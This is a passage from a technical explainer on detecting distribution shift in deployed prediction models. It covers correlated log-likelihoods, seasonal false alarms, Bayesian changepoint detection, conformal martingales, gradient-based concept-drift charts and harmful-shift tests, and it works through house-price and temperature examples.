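Suppose that x in the running example is the daily temperature instead of floor area, again with distribution N(0,1), and that successive days have a correlation of 0.9. (Seasons come later.) Because log p(x) depends on x², successive log-densities have a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81, and those k days apart have a correlation of 0.81ᵏ. If ρₖ is the correlation at a distance of k days and σ² the variance of a single log-density, the variance of an average over n days is

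(σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/n) ρₖ], with k running from 1 to n − 1.

For independent days the bracket is 1. Here, with n = 50, it is 8.6, so 50 days carry only as much information about the average as 6 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.1 to 0.29 nats, and limits calculated for independent days are far too tight:

| Alarm if the 50-day mean log-density is below | False alarms, independent days | False alarms, correlated days |
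|---|---|---|
| −1.594 (the 5% limit) | 5% | about 21% |
| −1.719 (three standard errors) | 0.4% | about 14% |

Correlation multiplies false alarms by about 30 for the stricter limit, compared with 4 for the looser one. In simulations in *Change-Point Detection under Dependence Based on Two-Sample U-Statistics* (2013), tests that assumed independence also raised far too many false alarms about a change in the average as the correlation increased.

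### A fixed reference or a sliding one?

A monitor can compare new data with a fixed reference set, such as last year's held-out data, or with a window of earlier data that moves forward as new data arrive. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) also describes a growing window, which keeps its starting point and adds each new observation.

A sliding window can miss a slow drift. Suppose the average floor area in the running example rises by 0.001 standard deviations with every home sold, and the monitor compares the latest 50 homes with the 50 before them. The two averages differ by 0.05 standard deviations on average, which is only a quarter of the standard error of √(2/50) = 0.2, however long the drift continues. After 2,000 sales, the average home is two standard deviations larger than in the training data. Comparing the latest 50 homes with that fixed reference would show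 a fall of 2 nats in the mean log-density, or 20 standard errors.

Longer windows make slow drift easier to detect. With windows of w homes, the difference is 0.001w and its standard error is √(2/w), so the difference reaches three standard errors when w is about 260. A drift ten times slower needs windows nearly five times as long. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue more generally in *The Window Dilemma* that the drift an analyst perceives depends on the choice of windows. In their example, the average of a normal distribution rises in steps from 0 to 10. Comparing the first half of the data with the second gives a difference of only about 5, because each half mixes old and new values. They conclude that drift detection is ill-posed. That seems too strong for a monitor with a fixed reference, because whether the current data still resemble the training data is a definite question.

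Ordinary seasonal change may raise an alarm every year. Suppose the season accounts for 80% of the variance in standardized daily temperature. The expected temperature then runs from −1.26 in midwinter to 1.26 in midsummer, with a variance of 0.2 around it. Under the fixed density N(0,1), the mean log-density is about −1.82 in midwinter and midsummer and −1.02 in spring and autumn. A one-sided test with either limit in the table would raise an alarm twice a year. A sliding window doesn't solve this problem, because the means of adjacent 50-day windows differ by about one standard deviation in the middle of every spring and autumn.

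Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems*, measured how comparing different seasons affected a warning system at an online marketplace for business services. The system was trained to predict whether a customer's spending over the next six months would fall well below that of the previous six. One customer it flagged was spending more than ever before. In the training data, the share of cases labelled as declines ranged from 2.4% when the comparison started after April to 9.3% when it started after October. When the researchers compared the same calendar months one year apart, about half of these declines disappeared, and the list of customers for staff to contact shrank from 119 to 79.

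A likelihood monitor can use the same remedy and compare this January's log-densities with last January's. This requires at least a year of history, and one unusual winter makes a poor reference for the next. Islam and Mohammed also found that their version missed customers whose spending had fallen and then stabilized. A monitor would similarly miss a shift that has lasted for more than a year, because the shift would also be in its reference data. A team that refreshes its reference set every quarter will have this problem sooner, because the set is effectively a sliding window, so it should keep the original set as well.

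### Conditioning on the season and on recent values

A more flexible solution is to model the inputs given the season, log p(x | day of year). In the temperature example, this density has the seasonal average as its mean and a variance of 0.2. Its average log-density is −0.61 on every day of the year, so the seasonal alarms stop. The monitor also becomes more sensitive to values that are unusual for the season. A midwinter temperature in midsummer has an unremarkable log-density of −1.72 under N(0,1), but −16.1 under the seasonal model.

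The predictive score can account for the season in the same way. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) describes a model of electricity demand based on the type of day, the time of year and smoothed temperatures, fitted to data from 2014 to 2017. The researchers deliberately left out inputs that only tracked the long-term trend, then looked for changepoints in the model's residuals. Including those inputs would have absorbed part of the change the researchers wanted to measure, as a sliding window would.

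A model with calendar inputs can still score differently across seasons, because some seasons are harder to predict. In *Adapting to Change* (2025), models of indoor temperature were much more accurate in winter than in summer, even though the data had no concept drift. The paper attributes this to heating, which keeps a building close to its set temperature in winter, whereas in summer the indoor temperature depends on the weather. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for studying shifts in health data, recommends setting monitoring thresholds by season.

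#### One-step-ahead likelihood

Conditioning on recent values removes short-term correlation. The joint log-likelihood of a sequence is a sum of one-step-ahead terms, log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), one per observation, and the monitor tracks these terms. With no seasons and a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive days, today's temperature given yesterday's follows N(0.9xₜ₋₁, 0.19). If this model is right, the prediction errors are independent, so the one-step log-likelihoods are too, and the standard error of their 50-day mean is again 0.1.

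The drawback is that a lasting shift quickly becomes part of the recent values. If the average temperature jumps by 2, the first day's prediction is too low by 2 on average, which lowers the expected log-likelihood by 10.5 nats. From the second day on, yesterday's value already contains the shift, so the prediction is too low by only 0.2 on average, which lowers the expected log-likelihood by 0.1 nats a day. A monitor that misses the first day's error may take months to detect the shift. Fan and colleagues use a likelihood-ratio test designed for this pattern of a large error followed by smaller ones. In their simulations, it detected changes in correlated data better than tests that assume independence.

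The analyst has to estimate the correlation from a period without a shift. *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (2020) finds that an estimate that is much too low increases false alarms. An undetected changepoint in the data makes the correlation look stronger than it is, which makes later changes harder to detect.

Isupova, Kuzin and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series Change Point Detection with Gaussian Processes*, instead test a whole window at once. They compute T, the squared Mahalanobis distance of the window's L values from their expected values, using the covariances between time steps. If nothing has changed, T follows a chi-squared distribution with L degrees of freedom. For example, suppose the temperature is 1.5 standard deviations above its expected value on each of ten days. Treating the days as independent gives T = 22.5, above the 5% test's upper limit of 20.5. With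 the correct correlations, T is 3.3, so the test no longer flags the warm spell. This is only just above the lower limit of 3.2, because ten identical temperatures vary less than expected.

### Leftover correlation and block-based thresholds

No model removes all the correlation, so the analyst should test the reference log-likelihoods for what remains. The usual choice is the Ljung-Box test, which combines the correlations rₖ at the first h distances:

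Q = n(n + 2) Σₖ rₖ² / (n − k).

Without correlation, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with h degrees of freedom. For 200 scores with a correlation of 0.2 between neighbours, and h = 1, Q is 8.1, well above the 5% limit of 3.84. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) uses the test to confirm that its simulated streams with seasonal or autoregressive components are correlated. It makes sense to test the log-likelihoods as well as the prediction errors, because when calm and turbulent periods alternate, the errors can be uncorrelated even though their squares, and therefore the log-likelihoods, are correlated.

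If some correlation remains, the threshold has to allow for it. The resampling method described earlier draws individual observations from the reference set, which destroys their order. A block-based version draws contiguous stretches instead:

1. Cut the held-out data into overlapping blocks as long as the monitor's batches.
2. Compute the mean log-likelihood of each block.
3. Set the limit at the 5th percentile of these means.

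For the correlated temperatures under N(0,1), this would move the 5% limit from −1.594 to about −2.0, given enough reference data. The false alarm rate would return to 5%, but the monitor would become much less sensitive. A doubling of the variance would trigger an alarm in only about a third of 50-day batches, although 18 independent observations would usually have been enough to detect it. Kulinski and colleagues saw the same loss of sensitivity in the sensor experiments described earlier when they calibrated on contiguous data. A year of daily readings also contains only seven separate 50-day blocks, so the estimated limit is uncertain.

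It is therefore better to model the correlation first and use blocks for any that remains. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) compares widening the variance estimate with monitoring the residuals of an autoregressive model. Widening the estimate worked when the correlation was weak and the change fairly large, but the paper recommends monitoring the residuals more generally.

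### Bayesian online changepoint detection

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, avoid choosing a window length. Their method keeps a probability for every possible run length, the number of observations since the last changepoint. It needs a prior probability H that a run ends at any given step, which is 1/250 if runs last 250 observations on average. It also needs a model of the data within a run. For each new observation x, the algorithm takes these steps:

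1. For every run length r, compute the predictive density π(r) of x, using only the last r observations. For r = 0, use the prior.
2. Let each run continue: the weight of r + 1 is P(r) × π(r) × (1 − H).
3. Let each run end: the weight of 0 is the sum of P(r) × π(r) × H over all r.
4. Divide the weights by their total to get the new probabilities.
5. Add x to the running averages that describe each surviving run.

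The total in step 4 is the one-step-ahead likelihood of x, averaged over all run lengths.

For example, suppose the values in a run vary around an unknown average with variance 1, the prior for that average is N(0, 4), and H is 0.01. The last 20 values averaged 0 and almost certainly belong to one run. The next three are 3.0, 2.8 and 3.2.

| After observing | Old run continues | New run began with 3.0 | Any other run length |
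|---|---|---|---|
| the first 20 values | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.8 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| 3.2 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

The value 3.0 alone could be an outlier. Its density is 0.005 under the old run and 0.073 under the prior, a ratio too small to outweigh the low prior probability of a change. The value 2.8 then fits a run that began with 3.0 about 20 times better than it fits the old one. An analyst could raise an alarm when the probability of a recent changepoint exceeds a threshold such as 0.9. Unlike the thresholds for CUSUM and martingales, this one has no guaranteed false-alarm rate, because the accuracy of the probabilities depends on H and the model.

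Adams and MacKay applied the method to 4,050 magnetic measurements taken while drilling a well. The most probable run length dropped to zero at abrupt changes between rock layers. The computation per observation grows with the length of the stream, but discarding very improbable run lengths keeps it roughly constant on average.

The original model assumes that observations within a run are independent, so a warm spell can look like a new run. In 2010, Yunus Saatçi, Ryan Turner and Carl Rasmussen replaced that model with a Gaussian process, which lets each run have its own smooth or periodic pattern. The predictive density in step 1 then depends on the order of the values as well as their average. This takes more computation, and Isupova and colleagues note that such Bayesian methods must approximate the integrals over the process's unknown settings. *Confirmatory Bayesian Online Change Point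 Detection in the Covariance Structure* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adds significance tests that confirm or reject each proposed changepoint, which helps when those settings are somewhat wrong.

### When forecast errors overlap

Forecasting many steps ahead also creates correlation. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects a monitor with a formal guarantee. Three pretrained models forecast the next 96 values at every step of five public data streams, including weather, road traffic and electricity use. A small adapter corrected the forecasts as outcomes arrived, and a conformal martingale monitored the adapter's errors. The monitored score was the sum of the squared errors, each divided by its predicted variance, which is −2 times the error term of the Gaussian log score.

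The monitor raised at least one alarm in each of 135 runs without added faults. Its design departed from the textbook version, so the researchers also replayed saved scores through a standard martingale with a 5% false-alarm limit. The martingale raised an alarm in all 180 runs, when at most 9 would be expected if the scores were exchangeable. These runs reuse the same five streams. Real streams also drift, so some of the alarms may have been justified.

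Overlap between forecasts can cause false alarms even when there is no drift. Two forecasts made one step apart share 95 of their 96 outcomes, so one surprising value affects 96 successive scores. The correlation between scores k steps apart is (96 − k)/96, and by the variance formula above, a long series of such scores is worth about 1/96 as many independent scores. In a simulation without drift, the standard martingale raised a false alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs, depending on how it broke ties, when every forecast had independent outcomes, and in 58 or 59 when successive forecasts shared outcomes.

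Using only every 96th score removes the overlap. On the real streams, this reduced the share of series with an alarm to 3–4%, compared with 63–67% for the same number of consecutive scores. But for hourly data it leaves only one score every four days. With scores from a single forecast distance, such as 24 steps ahead, the martingale still raised alarms in 21 to 90 of 90 runs, depending on the distance. Some of the correlation comes from the data themselves. For example, electricity scores were correlated with those from 168 hours earlier because of the weekly cycle.

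False alarms occurred even without the adapter, as the errors of the unadapted models triggered them in all 45 runs. The adapter could also cause false alarms on its own. In another simulation without drift, the scores rose slowly because the adapter's noise estimate was still settling. The monitor raised alarms in all 60 runs when the adapter learned the noise level, and in at most 3 when that level stayed fixed.

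The Ljung-Box test was an unreliable guide to these problems. Starting the noise estimate at its true value reduced the runs with an alarm to 2 of 60, although the test still found correlation in 58 of the 60 runs. On the weather stream, one enormous error made the other correlations look negligible, so the test found nothing, while the monitor raised more than 100 alarms per run. An analyst should therefore also run the complete monitor on long stretches of reference data and count the alarms.

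Adaptation can also hide a real change. After the researchers added a lasting shift, the adapter absorbed it within 96 steps, while the unadapted models' scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their normal level for at least 2,000 steps. A related betting detector caught the shift within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it monitored the unadapted models' errors, and in none when it monitored the adapter's. A team that updates a deployed model should therefore keep a frozen copy running and monitor its scores too.

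## Can the log-likelihood tell a change in the inputs from a change in the relation being predicted?

The log-likelihood can often suggest whether the inputs or the relation has changed, provided that outcomes are available and the monitor tracks log p(x) and log p(y|x) separately. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a misspecified model's average log p(y|x) can also fall when only the inputs change, and some changes in the relation leave that average unchanged.

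### Four patterns

| Mean log p(x) | Mean log p(y\|x) | What this suggests | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| steady | steady | no shift, or one that the averages miss | no shift: −1.419 and −0.997 |
| falling | steady | covariate shift that the model copes with | correct quadratic on N(2,1): −3.419 and −0.726 |
| steady | falling | concept shift | every outcome rises by 1: −1.419 and −2.160 |
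| falling | falling | covariate shift with a misspecified model or noisier outcomes, concept shift as well, or both | straight line on N(2,1): −3.419 and −4.346 |

Suppose every home sells for 1 more than it used to, perhaps because interest rates fell. The homes are the same, so the log input density stays at −1.419. The line's mean squared error rises from 0.43 to 1.43, which lowers the score by 1/(2 × 0.43) = 1.163 nats, from −0.997 to −2.160.

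Of the patterns in the table, a steady mean log-density with a falling score is the best evidence of concept shift, but a covariate shift can produce it too. Suppose eight ninths of the homes on the market are now average in size, and the rest are split equally between three standard deviations above average and three below. The average of x² is still 1, so the mean log-density is still −1.419. The line predicts the extreme homes badly, so its score falls to −1.625, although any given home would sell for the same price as before. A histogram of the log-densities would reveal this shift, so it makes sense to check the inputs in more than one way before concluding that the relation has changed.

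The distinction also depends on which inputs the team records. If price depends on the distance to a station but the model leaves it out, a rise in the share of remote homes looks like a concept shift, because homes of the same size now sell for less. Zhang, Bui and Apley (2022), in *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors*, note that concept shift often comes from hidden factors like this. One of their examples is a model that predicts whether hospital bacteria will resist an antibiotic. New equipment, staff changes or a seasonal outbreak could make that model out of date.

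### Why the inputs alone cannot reveal a concept shift

Any test that uses only the inputs and has a 5% false-alarm rate will still raise an alarm 5% of the time after every price rises by 1, because the homes it receives come from the same distribution as before. A better density model or a larger sample would not change this. If the inputs have also moved, the test may well raise an alarm, but it would have done so just as often if the relation had stayed the same.

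An alarm on the inputs can still be a reason to suspect that the relation has changed, since one event, such as a rise in interest rates, often changes both. But that inference requires some knowledge of the housing market. Until sales prices arrive, the monitor can provide only the first column of the table.

### Splitting a loss between inputs and relation

When both log-likelihoods fall, the natural next step is to compare homes of the same size. At x = 2, the line's score averages −1.730 before any shift, and a pure covariate shift to N(2,1) wouldn't change that average. If prices had also risen by 1, it would fall to −4.985.

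Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky turn this comparison into an accounting method called DISDE, in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). Write R_old(x) for the average loss at x under the old relation and R_new(x) for the average loss under the new one. The method compares the two relations on a shared distribution of inputs, s, which should cover inputs that occur in both datasets. With p for the old inputs and q for the new ones, the increase in loss is the sum of three terms:

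1. E_s[R_old] − E_p[R_old], from moving the old inputs to the shared ones;
2. E_s[R_new − R_old], from changing the relation while the inputs stay fixed;
3. E_q[R_new] − E_s[R_new], from moving the shared inputs to the new ones.

Suppose homes become two standard deviations larger and every price also rises by 1. The line's NLL rises from 0.997 to 8.299. With N(1,1) as the shared distribution, halfway between the old and new inputs, the three terms are 0.52, 1.86 and 4.92 nats. The second term, which comes from the change in relation, is about a quarter of the increase. The other two come from the change in inputs.

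That split depends on the choice of s. The same rise in prices increases the loss by 1.16 nats on the old inputs and 3.95 on the new ones, because the line already predicts too low a price for large homes and the rise adds to that error. The practical reason for using a shared distribution is that few large homes sold under the old relation and few small ones under the new, so R_old and R_new can't be estimated everywhere from the data. If the two sets of inputs barely overlap, the middle term covers only a small part of the market, and a low value is weak evidence about the rest.

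The split can help the team decide what to do next. A large middle term means the old outcomes are a poor guide even for familiar homes. A large third term points to homes that the training data barely covered, and the team may have to collect new outcomes for them.

### A concept shift that the average score misses

Suppose that the inputs stay the same, the slope of the true relation rises by 0.4, and the noise variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Buyers now pay more for extra space, and they also agree more closely on what a home is worth. The line's mean squared error is

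0.4² + 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.43,

where 0.18 is the curvature that the line always missed. This is exactly what it was before, so the mean score is still −0.997.

The model has nevertheless become worse for some homes and better for others. Its average score falls from −1.730 to −3.962 at x = 2 and rises from −1.730 to −0.613 at x = −2. Refitting the line would raise the overall average by 0.233 nats per home, to −0.764.

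Zhang and colleagues detect such changes by monitoring the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. (Its usual name is the Fisher score vector, which has nothing to do with the log score.) For a line with intercept a, slope b and variance σ², each home contributes

intercept gradient = (y − a − bx) / σ²,

slope gradient = (y − a − bx) x / σ².

A positive slope gradient means a steeper line would have given this outcome a higher density. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters at which the average gradient over the training data is zero, even if the model is misspecified. In the example, the average slope gradient moves from 0 to 0.4/0.43 = 0.93 after the shift, because large homes sell for more than predicted and small ones for less than before. By the three-standard-error criterion used earlier, about 65 homes would be enough to detect this change.

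#### From gradients to an alarm

Zhang and colleagues keep an exponentially weighted moving average like the one described earlier, but of the gradient vector instead of the log-likelihood. They raise an alarm when the squared Mahalanobis distance between this average and its mean on held-out data exceeds a limit. Before monitoring begins, they apply the same test to the training data, because a model fitted to several years of data may already average over two different relations. If the test detects drift, they discard the older data and refit the model.

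After an alarm, the gradients also show which parameters changed, although correlated inputs complicate this. If floor area and room count have a correlation of 0.9 and only the coefficient of floor area rises, the gradient for room count still moves by 90% as much as the gradient for floor area. Multiplying the average gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which describes how the parameters' gradients vary together, corrects for the correlation. In the running example, this means multiplying the average gradient of 0.93 by 0.43, which recovers the true increase of 0.4.

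#### The credit-card data

The main test used data on 196,587 credit-card customers of a financial company, of whom 1.8% defaulted within nine months. Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on data from 2003 to 2005, set the charts' limits using 2006 data, and monitored the data from January 2007 to August 2008. Both models gave similar results. The gradient chart signalled consistently from about March 2007, while a chart of classification errors did not do so until about January 2008, after the stock market had begun to fall.

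The separated gradients plausibly explained the change. The intercept drifted upwards, which means applicants with the same characteristics had become more likely to default. The coefficient of a credit score from an older model drifted downwards, as one might expect of a score fitted to even earlier data.

A default is visible on the day it happens, but a customer counts as a non-defaulter only after nine months, so the only recent customers with known outcomes are defaulters. To avoid a sample made up entirely of defaulters, the researchers grouped each day's defaults with the customers who reached nine months that day without defaulting. House prices have a similar problem if overpriced homes take longer to sell.

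The impressive ten-month lead comes from a single historical episode and a comparison with a weak alternative. The error chart turned each predicted probability into a yes or no before counting mistakes, which discards most of the information a log score would keep. Zhang and colleagues also report that their chart did better than the alternatives in every simulation they tried, often by a wide margin. But it is unclear how much of the lead in the credit data would remain against a chart of the average log score.

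#### Limits that match the stated false-alarm rate

The original method sets its limit at a high percentile of the distances on held-out data. Wu and Apley (2026) say in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* that the method needs at least 10,000 held-out observations for a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per observation. In their simulation with 2,000 observations, half of them held out, the actual rate exceeded 0.06, more than 60 times the target.

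Their replacement uses all the data for fitting and finds the limit by resampling:

1. Draw a sample of the same size as the training data, with replacement. It contains about 63% of the distinct rows.
2. Refit the model to that sample and compute the gradients on the rows left out.
3. Draw long artificial streams from those gradients and run the chart on each.
4. Repeat with new samples, and set the limit for each time step at the required percentile.

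The artificial streams vary too much because each one comes from a small set of left-out rows whose average is off by chance. Wu and Apley derive a correction for this. With 2,000 observations and a moving average that gives each new observation a weight of 0.01, the correction is about 25% of the variance once the chart has settled. After the correction, the false-alarm rate stayed close to 0.001, both in this simulation and for a neural network that predicted the energy of a simulated oscillator. Setting the limits for the network took 3.2 minutes on eight processor cores.

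The 0.001 figure applies to each time step separately. Wu and Apley don't control the average time to a false alarm, which they consider would take too much computation to calculate. Their derivation also assumes independent observations and a correctly specified model, so a team with seasonal data should still test the complete monitor on long reference streams.

#### Which models have a usable gradient?

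For a large neural network, both papers suggest monitoring only the parameters of the last layer, which keeps the number of gradients manageable. In the oscillator test, this meant monitoring 33 of a few thousand parameters. The model doesn't have to output a density. For example, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, use the gradient of a quantile-regression loss to decide when to update the predictive model of a simulated manufacturing process.

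Random forests and boosted trees, which are very common for tabular data, have no fixed parameters to differentiate. A simple substitute would be monitoring the prediction error multiplied by each input. For a straight line, this product is proportional to the slope gradient. For other models, it should still detect errors that have begun to depend on an input.

### When a covariate shift moves the gradient

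If the model is correct, the average gradient stays at zero even when the inputs change. The gradients can still become more scattered, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and this can trigger the combined chart. Charts of single parameters are less prone to these false alarms.

When the model is misspecified, a covariate shift can change the best-fitting parameters even if the relation stays the same. Wu and Apley prove that the average itself changes whenever those parameters do. For example, when the inputs follow N(2,1), the line that best fits the unchanged curve has a slope of 2.2 instead of 1. The table gives the averages for the running example.

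| Change | Log p(x) | Log p(y\|x) | Intercept gradient | Slope gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.419 | −0.997 | 0 | 0 |
| Every outcome rises by 1 | −1.419 | −2.160 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Slope rises, noise falls | −1.419 | −0.997 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Inputs move to N(2, 1) | −3.419 | −4.346 | 2.79 | 8.37 |
| Inputs move to N(0, 0.25) | −1.044 | −0.860 | −0.52 | 0 |
| Inputs move to N(0.8, 0.36) | −1.419 | −0.911 | 0 | 0.40 |

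The shift to N(2,1) moves the slope gradient nine times as far as the real change in slope does. The last row is easier to misread, because the average log-density hasn't changed, the score has improved slightly, and the slope gradient has risen. Someone who looked only at these four averages might well conclude that buyers now pay more for space. Checking the average floor area, which has risen by 0.8 standard deviations, would correct the mistake.

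### WATCH: adapt to the inputs first, then test what remains

Another approach is to allow for the change in the inputs before testing the errors. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, do this with conformal martingales, which bet on the ranks of new observations. Their method runs two of them side by side:

1. The first martingale looks only at the inputs, and ranks each one by its distance from its nearest neighbour.
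2. The second ranks the prediction errors |y − μ(x)|. If the model's variance is constant, this is equivalent to ranking by log p(y|x).
3. When the wealth of the first martingale passes a threshold, the method freezes the calibration data and starts to estimate the density ratio w(x), using a classifier that learns to tell old inputs from new ones.
4. From then on, each calibration observation counts in proportion to its w(x) when the second martingale computes a rank.
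5. The method raises an alarm only if the second martingale's wealth passes its own threshold.

To see what the weights do, suppose the calibration data contain eight ordinary homes with errors below 0.8 and two large homes with errors of 1.0 and 1.6. A new large home has an error of 1.2. Only one of the ten calibration errors is larger, so the new one ranks in roughly the top 9–18%, depending on how the method counts the new error itself. If large homes have gone from a fifth of the market to four fifths, each large home gets a weight of 4 and each ordinary one a weight of 0.25, and the new error ranks in the top 29–57%. An error of this size is not unusual for a large home, so it provides little evidence that the relation has changed.

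The method uses both martingales to diagnose a shift. If only the input martingale raises an alarm, the method treats the shift as mild and carries on. If only the error martingale does, the method reports a concept shift. If both do, it reports a covariate shift too extreme to adapt to.

#### Results on regression data

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on three regression datasets, with a neural network as the predictor. In one test, survey data on medical spending shifted towards younger and better-educated people, whose outcomes are easier to predict. An ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm anyway. WATCH raised no alarm, and it narrowed its prediction intervals while keeping their coverage at about 90%.

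They then simulated concept shifts by altering the outcomes according to the values of chosen inputs. The next table gives the average detection delay, in observations, when each method had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The last column covers the betting method from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model*, which monitors how often prediction intervals miss.

| Dataset | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Interval misses |
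|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

WATCH was three to five times faster than monitoring interval misses, probably because a rank uses the size of every error, while an interval records only a hit or a miss. The weights did not affect speed, but they prevent unnecessary alarms when the inputs change. WATCH's advantage over interval misses shrank under a weaker guarantee, an average of 20,000 observations before a false alarm. The delays were then 102, 156 and 143 observations for WATCH and 111, 154 and 193 for interval misses.

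#### When the ratio estimate is too simple

The second martingale jointly tests whether the relation is unchanged and whether the estimated ratio is right. In a simulation where no straight boundary separated the old inputs from the new ones, Prinster and colleagues estimated the ratio first with logistic regression and then with a neural network. With logistic regression, the intervals stayed too wide, coverage rose well above its target, and the method raised an alarm although the relation hadn't changed. With the neural network, the method adapted to the same shift without raising an alarm.

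Whether a shift is "too extreme to adapt to" depends on the estimator as well as the shift, as the running example shows. For the shift to N(2,1), the logarithm of the density ratio is 2x − 2, a straight line that logistic regression can represent. For the contraction to N(0, 0.25), it is log 2 − 1.5x². The best straight line through that symmetric curve is flat, so logistic regression on x alone would miss the change in the inputs. The prediction errors would then look smaller than expected, and enough of them would trigger an alarm.

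The false-alarm guarantee also depends on conditions that the practical method may not meet. The theorem behind the guarantee requires independent ranks, and a later version of the paper corrected the theorem by adding a condition on how the data may depend on their past. Pure covariate shift meets that condition. But the practical method compares all new errors with the same fixed calibration set, so any peculiarity of that set affects every rank. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if the calibration set is large enough to match the true distribution of errors, or if the method draws a new set each time.

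The diagnosis is least reliable when the inputs and the relation change together. Both martingales will then probably raise an alarm, and WATCH will report an extreme covariate shift. The inputs-only martingale can also miss a subtle shift, and the shift's effect on the errors then looks like a change in the relation. Before acting on either diagnosis, a team should compare the errors on similar homes sold before and after the alarm.

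## Does an alarm mean that the predictions have become worse?

An alarm on the input density means that the inputs have become unusual, but the predictions may be as good as before. A shift is harmful if it raises the model's average error by more than a tolerated amount, and benign otherwise. The team chooses the error measure and the tolerance. An estate agency might accept a rise in its average price error from 6% to 7%, but not to 10%.

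### Why the input density can't settle the question

The input density describes where the training inputs were and does not depend on the regression model or the outcomes. In the running example, the shift to N(2,1) lowers the mean log-density by the same amount whichever model the team uses. However, it raises the straight line's mean squared error almost eightfold and does not harm the correct quadratic.

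*Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (Mougan and Nielsen, 2022) gives an even simpler case, a column of random noise unrelated to the outcome. If such a column is standard normal and its mean shifts by five standard deviations, the log-density falls by 12.5 nats on average, but the predictions of a model that ignores the column don't change.

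The damage from drift can depend partly on how strongly the model responds to the inputs that moved. In *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, Landers (2026) considers a model that stays fixed while its inputs drift. Under certain conditions, the product of the model's slope and the speed of the drift in the same direction limits how much the expected loss can vary over time. Drift in a direction where the model is flat then does little damage.

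The conditions can fail because the true outcome also varies with the inputs. The straight line has a slope of 1, so its prediction rises by the same amount when a home's x increases from 0 to 1 as when it increases from 1 to 2. But its expected squared error falls from 0.34 to 0.25 over the first increase and rises to 1.06 over the second. Landers adds a separate term to the bound for such effects, and flattening the model doesn't in general reduce that term. For example, a price model that wrongly ignores the age of a home is flat with respect to age, but its errors may still grow as older homes come on the market.

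### Monitoring the error itself

When outcomes are available, the most direct solution is to test whether the error has risen. Podkopaev and Ramdas, in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, do this in three steps:

1. Before release, compute the average loss on held-out data and an upper confidence bound U on its true value.
2. After each new outcome, update a lower confidence bound L on the average loss since release. This bound has to hold at all times simultaneously.
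3. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

If each bound fails with probability at most 2.5%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. An alarm after a benign shift counts as false here, whereas the betting-based tests described earlier test for any change. The guarantee holds under covariate shift, concept shift and gradual drift, provided the observations are independent.

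Suppose a team counts how often sale prices fall outside the straight line's 90% interval, and 9% of reference homes do. With 1,000 held-out homes, U might be 11.5%, and a tolerance of 5 percentage points puts the alarm limit at 16.5%. After the shift to N(2,1), 47% of prices fall outside the interval, so the monitor should eventually raise an alarm.

The delay can be long because L refers to the average since release. If the shift comes after 1,000 ordinary homes, the average takes about 250 shifted homes to reach 16.5%, and L takes longer. After 10,000 ordinary homes, the average takes about 2,500. Podkopaev and Ramdas mention the remedy of starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. As with CUSUM, this no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but it guarantees an average time between false alarms.

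The loss also has to be bounded. Otherwise, one enormous loss could dominate the average, and no finite sample could rule that out without further assumptions. The raw log score is unbounded, so it doesn't qualify, but a team can monitor a version with upper and lower limits. Squared error qualifies only if the outcomes have known limits, an assumption that is more reasonable for rainfall than for financial losses.

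#### Harmful and benign shifts in practice

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on damaged pictures of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points in the error rate. Of the types of damage tested, only moving the digit within the picture consistently harmed the classifier, although it looks the mildest to a person. In a second test, a classifier returned sets of possible labels for photographs with three levels of added fog. Only the densest fog consistently lowered the coverage of those sets by more than 5 percentage points.

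They also ran conformal martingales on two slow drifts in the proportions of two classes. The martingales behaved similarly in both, even though they ranked a score based on the true labels and only one drift moved the classifier's accuracy outside the tolerance. So even a change in the distribution of errors is not necessarily harmful.

The method needs outcomes for at least some cases. They may arrive late, but this delays the alarm. If homes take six months to sell, the monitor always evaluates predictions made six months earlier.

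### Predicting errors when there are no outcomes

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model to estimate the first model's errors when the true outcomes are unavailable. Predicting the size of an error can be easier than predicting the outcome, because the second model only has to identify the kinds of input on which the first does badly.

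The error model is usually inaccurate, so the method uses it only to sort cases into two groups. It sets one cut-off for the true error and another for the predicted error, using the pair that catches the most high-error cases in labelled reference data while keeping low-error cases below 20% of those flagged. After release, the monitor tracks the fraction of new cases whose predicted error is above the cut-off, again with confidence bounds that hold at all times.

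In the running example, an error model could learn that the straight line does badly for very small and very large homes. Suppose it flags homes more than 1.65 standard deviations from the average:

| Change | Homes flagged | Line's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.43 |
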